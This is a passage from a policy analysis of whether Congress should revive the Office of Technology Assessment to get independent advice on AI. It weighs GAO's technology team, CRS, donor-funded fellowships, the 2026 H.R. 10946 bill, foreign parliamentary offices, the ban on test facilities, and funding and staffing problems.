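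Congress liked GAO's technology assessments but was slow to fund more of them. Bills to give GAO a formal assessment program failed in 2004, and the House rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a new center. In 2007 Senate appropriators considered a separate office but decided against it because of budget constraints. Congress gave GAO $2.5 million for assessments in fiscal year 2008. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 in about 18 years, or less than one a year.

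The biggest change came in January 2019, when GAO announced its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA). The team started with 49 staff, planned to grow to between 100 and 140 depending on demand from Congress, and has since passed 100. That is not far below OTA's permanent staff, but the comparison overstates GAO's capacity to do OTA's work, because STAA also audits federal science programs, writes guides to estimating costs and schedules, and runs a laboratory for new auditing methods. During the 2019–2020 Congress, a member of the House Science Committee said at a hearing that GAO was "still far from filling the gap" OTA had left.

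STAA has since published several assessments of AI. One, from April 2025, examined the environmental and human effects of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. GAO found that the technology could use a great deal of energy and water, displace workers and spread false information. It could not estimate the size of these effects precisely, partly because AI was changing quickly and partly because developers did not disclose important technical details. Better analysts alone could not have solved the disclosure problem, since GAO depended on companies for that information. Like OTA, GAO offered policy options.

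Unlike OTA, GAO also has no board to choose its technology studies and vouch for them. It has no specific statutory mandate for technology assessment either, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2020. Congress has directed the work through reports that accompany its yearly spending bills, and in several years those reports did not mention it. A statute would make the program more secure, but only up to a point, since Congress closed OTA even though the office had a statute, which is still in force.

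The larger risk is to GAO's budget. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut to GAO, according to CSRL's *OTA* page. The cut did not become law, and the November 2025 spending act kept GAO at about $812 million for fiscal year 2026, roughly the same as the year before. STAA is harder to single out than OTA was because it is part of a much bigger agency, but the proposed cut showed how a dispute over GAO's audits could damage STAA's technology work too.

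### CRS and borrowed experts

The CRS science division that Packard mentioned in 1995 no longer exists as a separate unit. Genevieve Knezo, a CRS science policy specialist, worked in the Science Policy Research Division when she wrote about OTA in 1978, but by a 2006 House hearing, CRS listed her under "Resources, Science, and Industry". Combining divisions does not necessarily mean losing scientists, and CRS still writes policy briefings on AI and other technologies. But its main strength is answering questions quickly for every member and committee. It was not set up to run two-year studies with outside panels, which is one reason the Senate committee opposed the merger in 1995.

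Congress also borrows experts from outside programs. TechCongress places engineers and other technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year, where they help draft bills, prepare hearings and explain technical questions. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar program, which also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. Philanthropic donors pay for much of both programs, so an office can get an AI specialist without using its own budget.

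That arrangement lets donors influence which experts Congress hears from. In 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress. Critics objected that the foundation had ties to leading AI companies and strong views about AI's dangers, and that its money could tilt legislation toward those companies and views. Horizon denied promoting an agenda, but a donor can have influence without instructing fellows, by choosing which fellowships to fund. Fellows also serve one office at a time and then leave. Their advice can be excellent, but other members cannot read it and outsiders cannot review it.

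### Who reads the advice?

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether it needed a separate source of advice on science and technology. CRS hired the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments on management, to conduct it. In October 2019 the academy reported that Congress needed more expertise of its own just as "nearly every" measure of its capacity was getting worse. Committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, partly because the Congress that closed OTA also cut House committee staff by a third.

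The study therefore closely examined Congress's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to understand and use the expert information it already receives. If nobody on a committee can follow a technical report, the committee gains little from receiving another. This is a good reason not to treat OTA's closure as the whole problem, since committee staff were OTA's most devoted readers and Congress had lost many of them as well.

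The National Academy of Public Administration considered three options. Congress could strengthen CRS and GAO, create a separate agency, or strengthen the two existing agencies and add a small office under a congressional science and technology adviser. The Academy recommended the third. The adviser's office would help committees recruit people with scientific training and do horizon scanning, which means short studies to identify technological developments likely to need attention later. A council would coordinate the office's work with that of CRS and GAO.

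The study did not evaluate restoring OTA itself, on the grounds that Congress had been building up technology assessment at GAO since 2002. That reason was unsatisfying because Congress had asked whether it needed a separate body, and the fact that GAO does similar work does not show that its work is good enough. Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman took up that question in their 2020 paper and argued for a new office devoted to technology assessment.

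## What has been proposed to bring the office back for AI, and would it work?

When Graves and Schuman published their paper, members of Congress had been trying to revive OTA for more than 15 years. Congress could restart the office just by funding it, so several of the attempts were amendments to the annual bill that pays for Congress.

### Attempts before 2026

Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, led the early attempts to revive OTA. The House rejected his 2004 amendment for a new technology assessment center by 252 votes to 115, Common Dreams (2006) reported. In 2016, the House voted 223 to 179 against an amendment by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, to fund OTA itself. Support had risen from 31 to 45 percent of those voting, although the two proposals differed.

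The campaign to revive OTA came closest to succeeding in 2019, after Democrats had won the House. *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* (Cahlink, 2019) reported that they had proposed $6 million for the office. The Appropriations Committee approved the money in May, but the full House did not pass it, although the summary of the Congressional Research Service's history states that it did. The history's appendix lists only the committee's approval. House leaders kept the bill off the floor because of a dispute over members' pay, and the final law gave OTA nothing. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) largely blames the National Academy of Public Administration's review for this, an odd outcome given that the review had declined to evaluate restoring OTA.

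A temporary House committee on modernizing Congress also recommended "reestablishing and restructuring an improved Office of Technology Assessment". The House left this proposal out of the resolution it passed in March 2020 to carry out the committee's recommendations.

In September 2019 Takano and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced nearly identical bills to rename and redesign OTA. The bills would have let any member request a study and let staff brief members without the Board's approval. Neither bill got out of committee. Takano's had 51 cosponsors, one of them a Republican. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reports that he tried again with 31 cosponsors in 2022 and 11 in 2023, all Democrats. Tillis's staff later said he did not intend to sponsor another version. The number of cosponsors fell just as ChatGPT was making AI a leading subject in Congress, though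 cosponsor counts partly reflect how hard a sponsor recruits.

### Advice on AI without OTA

Instead of reviving the office, Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate, and three colleagues from both parties held nine ad hoc AI Insight Forums in 2023, where invited guests talked to senators in closed sessions. More than 60 senators attended the first, on September 13. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman, union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the meeting was closed and that senators could not question the guests aloud. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, did not attend and compared the event to a cocktail party for technology companies.

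Later forums gave academics and advocates a larger role, and the organizers published participants' written statements. But nobody was assigned to check one guest's claims against another's and send a draft out for review, which was most of what OTA's staff did. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 that called for raising nondefense federal spending on AI to $32 billion a year.

The House set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Their December 2024 report made 89 recommendations and advised Congress to legislate in small steps because AI was changing so quickly. That advice only works if Congress keeps learning between laws, and the task force was temporary. Obernolte later became the first Republican since 2019 to put his name to a House bill reviving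 OTA.

### The October 2026 bill

Takano introduced that bill, H.R. 10946, on October 29, 2026, with Obernolte and Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia, Sean Casten of Illinois, and Bill Foster of Illinois. The bill would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. In Beyer's announcement of the bill, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Takano said Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future". Beyer and Foster both named AI as a reason for the bill.

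*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes the proposal's main provisions, which differ from those of the 1972 Act in several ways.

| | 1972 Act | H.R. 10946 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Committee chairs, the Board, or the director in consultation with the Board | Takano says members would work with the office's experts and get feedback on legislation |
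| Deadline | None | Two weeks to answer a question |
| Outside experts | Advisory council, panels and contractors | Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups could join the staff for up to a year |
| GAO and CRS | Their heads sit on the advisory council | The office must coordinate with both to avoid duplicating their work |
| Money | A separate appropriation each year | No amount specified |

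The two-week deadline is new. Takano's previous version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), required only that the office work "as expeditiously, effectively, and efficiently as possible". It would have let any member request a full assessment, with the Board reviewing each request.

As of early November 2026, the bill had been introduced but had not advanced. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session of Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Even if it passes, the office cannot open until Congress appropriates money for it. If Congress instead funded the office without passing the bill, the office would reopen as established in 1972, with the same restrictions on who may request assessments.

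Two other proposals would leave OTA closed. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) proposes a congressional science and technology adviser, much as the National Academy of Public Administration recommended in 2019. Under the commission's draft *Tech CONNECT Act bill* (2026), the adviser would be chosen from a list of six CRS and GAO employees, and either chamber could remove the adviser by its own resolution. OTA's evenly divided Board gave its director much stronger protection. In March 2026 testimony to House appropriators, Wilson (2026) asked for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, noting that congressional staff feel behind on AI and unsure how the rules allow them to use it. Such an office could help Congress use AI well, but that would not equip Congress to regulate it.

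### Why people want it back

Supporters' best argument is that Congress gets much of its information about AI from companies that sell it. Moran (2026) reports in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 people. These lobbyists also work on many issues other than AI, but no committee has a comparable staff of its own.

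Kate Kohn's essay for the Federation of American Scientists cites a draft bill that AI companies' lobbyists are circulating. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. To judge those thresholds, a committee would have to know which AI failures fall below them, how often such failures happen and how much warning anyone would get. The companies are well placed to provide that information, but they have an obvious interest in what it shows.

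The idea also has support on the right, at least outside Congress. Kosar and Graves, writing for the free-market R Street Institute, argued that ignorance of technology leads to panics and bad laws, and that restoring OTA's funding was "not a partisan issue". The Washington Examiner's *Restoring Congress's Brain* similarly argues that a smarter Congress might intervene "less clumsily or not at all". In the announcement of the new bill, Obernolte said he hoped for laws that do not unnecessarily hinder innovation.

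These supporters want the office for nearly opposite reasons. Moran wants a counterweight to the technology industry, while the conservatives hope that better information will restrain regulators. An office that reported honestly would sometimes disappoint both sides, and it could lose half its supporters after its first major report on AI regulation.

### Could it keep up with AI?

OTA's assessments usually took 18 months to two years. AI companies now release new models every few months, so a study of any particular model would be out of date before the Board could vote to release it.

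But many of Congress's questions change more slowly than AI models do. Questions such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm, or how a region should supply electricity to data centers, will still be unresolved in two years. OTA's 1985 warning about inflated expectations for AI was still useful several years later.

Supporters point to the two-week deadline as a way to handle urgent questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* says the act would provide a fast track for new problems alongside deeper studies of long-term ones. But fast answers rely on knowledge that slow studies produce. OTA's quick briefings after the Oklahoma City bombing, for example, depended on its earlier studies.

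The deadline could also overwhelm a small staff. If each of the 535 senators and representatives sent one question a month, the office would have to answer 6,420 a year. Each of 30 employees would have to answer more than 200, on top of any long studies. The office would need the power to turn questions away to avoid becoming a smaller CRS.

Foreign parliaments offer some evidence that an assessment office can work faster than OTA did. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had an office known as TAB since 1990, which a research institute in Karlsruhe runs under contract. Within about six months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, TAB published a substantial background paper on how such systems work, where people might use them and what they could mean for education and research. The paper drew on existing research and was not a full assessment. OpenAI released a more capable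 model, GPT-4, before the paper came out, but the basic explanation did not depend on which model was newest. Members of parliament had that explanation while they were still working out what to ask.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, specializes in briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review. Since 1987, the European Parliament has had a panel of its own members that chooses topics and pays outside researchers to do much of the work. All three offices still exist three decades after OTA closed. Denmark, however, ended its technology board's statutory role, and the board became a private foundation in 2012.

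TAB's paper is good evidence that six months is enough for a useful study of a new AI system. The British office is weaker evidence for reviving OTA, since Congress already gets short briefings from CRS and GAO. In September 2025, for example, GAO published a two-page explainer on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

### A ban that matters more for AI

The 2023 bill would have kept the 1972 Act's ban on operating test facilities. The ban originally stopped a small advisory office from building expensive equipment, but for AI it could rule out some of the most useful work an assessor can do.

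Testing is the main way to find out whether an AI model will help someone build a weapon or deceive its users. The office would probably be operating a test facility if it had a permanent unit that ran models on its own computers with their safeguards switched off, but probably not if an analyst typed questions into a commercial chatbot. It could also hire contractors to run tests or rely on results from companies and government testers. But federal testing of AI models takes place in the executive branch, and Congress created OTA to avoid depending on that branch's experts.

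The polygraph study shows how the ban would limit a revived office. OTA could show that nobody had properly tested polygraph screening, but it could not run the missing experiment. An office studying AI would often have the same problem, even though the missing test might take only a few weeks. Congress could fix this with a short amendment allowing the office to test software.

The old Act also gave the Board subpoena power, which might help a revived office get the kind of technical details that AI developers did not disclose to GAO. But because the Board would be evenly divided between the parties, at least one member would have to side with the other party to issue a subpoena.

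### Money and people

In the most recent request for OTA funding, 34 House Democrats sought $6 million for fiscal year 2026. That is less than a fifth of OTA's 1992 budget in 2019 dollars, and adjusting for inflation since 2019 would make the share even smaller. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, including benefits and office expenses, $6 million would pay for 30 people. Zach Graves has estimated that a revived office would need about $100 million a year, or roughly an eighth of GAO's budget.

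Even the larger figure is small compared with the sums that depend on AI policy, such as the $32 billion a year in the Senate roadmap. The gap between the two figures is the more serious problem. Supporters describe an office that would answer members within two weeks, carry out in-depth studies and keep up with AI, but they ask for enough money to do perhaps one of those things. A $6 million office could be a sensible start if Congress meant to expand it, but otherwise it could disappoint its users and give opponents a reason to close it again.

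Hiring would be hard at either price, because leading AI companies pay experienced researchers many times a federal salary. The bill proposes borrowing people on leave from universities and industry, and OTA did well with temporary specialists. But a one-year limit is shorter than a typical OTA assessment, so a borrowed expert might leave before the study was finished. An expert on leave from an AI company would also have a personal stake in how the office treated that company. The office could keep such people off studies that affect their employers, but a few companies employ much of the AI talent, so this could exclude many of the best candidates.

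### Does GAO already do this?

GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that the agency could now meet "almost any congressional S&T need". In a September 2025 statement that Duffany quotes, GAO counted close to 40 technology assessments since 2019, or about six a year, compared with less than one a year previously. It had also begun an annual report on emerging technologies.

The Federation of American Scientists replies that GAO mainly evaluates existing programs, while CRS has to cover every subject before Congress. That is true of the two agencies as a whole, but GAO's technology team does look ahead. A duty to coordinate would manage the overlap but not remove it. A new office might also compete with GAO for the same scarce specialists.

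A separate office would still have two advantages. A board of members from both parties would choose its studies and have a reason to defend them, and its funding would not depend on how Congress felt about GAO's audits. In June 2025, when House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that it would have to curtail its investment in science and technology and stop all technical assistance. But OTA had both a board and its own budget line in 1995, and the budget line made it easy to cut. If Congress mainly wants more AI assessments soon, expanding GAO's team would be quicker. The stronger reason to build a new office is to give members of both parties some control over what it studies.

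### Would members protect it and use it?

AI could easily make enemies for a new office, as missile defense did for OTA. A report finding that an AI safety rule would do little, or that companies were understating a danger, would anger people with money and allies in Congress. To prepare for this, the 2023 bill called for the office to take equal numbers of requests from each party, as far as practicable. It also called for party leaders in each chamber to appoint the Board jointly, in place of the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore. Equal numbers might reassure the minority party, but they could also oblige the office to take a weaker request over a stronger one. Under joint appointment, a single leader who disliked the office could leave it without a board by refusing to agree on members.

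Congress's lack of demand for the office is harder to fix by redesigning it. Michael McCord, a member of the panel that wrote the 2019 review, told the House Science Committee that he doubted Congress would sustain a new office, because it had chosen for 25 years not to restore OTA. Daniel Schuman, who wants an independent office, told Duffany in 2025 that it was "difficult to imagine this happening under the current circumstances". Public worry about AI may have changed those circumstances somewhat. Duffany cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. But voters who worry about AI are more likely to ask for laws than for an office to study them.

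Giving every member a prompt answer is the most promising way to build demand beyond the committees, but it could also weaken the office's credibility. Erica Goldman's essay for the Federation of American Scientists cites a 2003 study of what makes scientific advice influential, which found that most efforts to improve one of three qualities (relevance, credibility or legitimacy) succeed "at the expense of the others". A two-week answer leaves little time for outside review or for a panel with opposing views. If a member quotes a hurried answer in a floor debate and it turns out to be wrong, opponents will hold it against the long studies as well. The office could reduce that risk by labeling quick answers as staff advice and keeping them separate from reviewed assessments, though readers may ignore such labels, as some did with Carter's missile defense paper.
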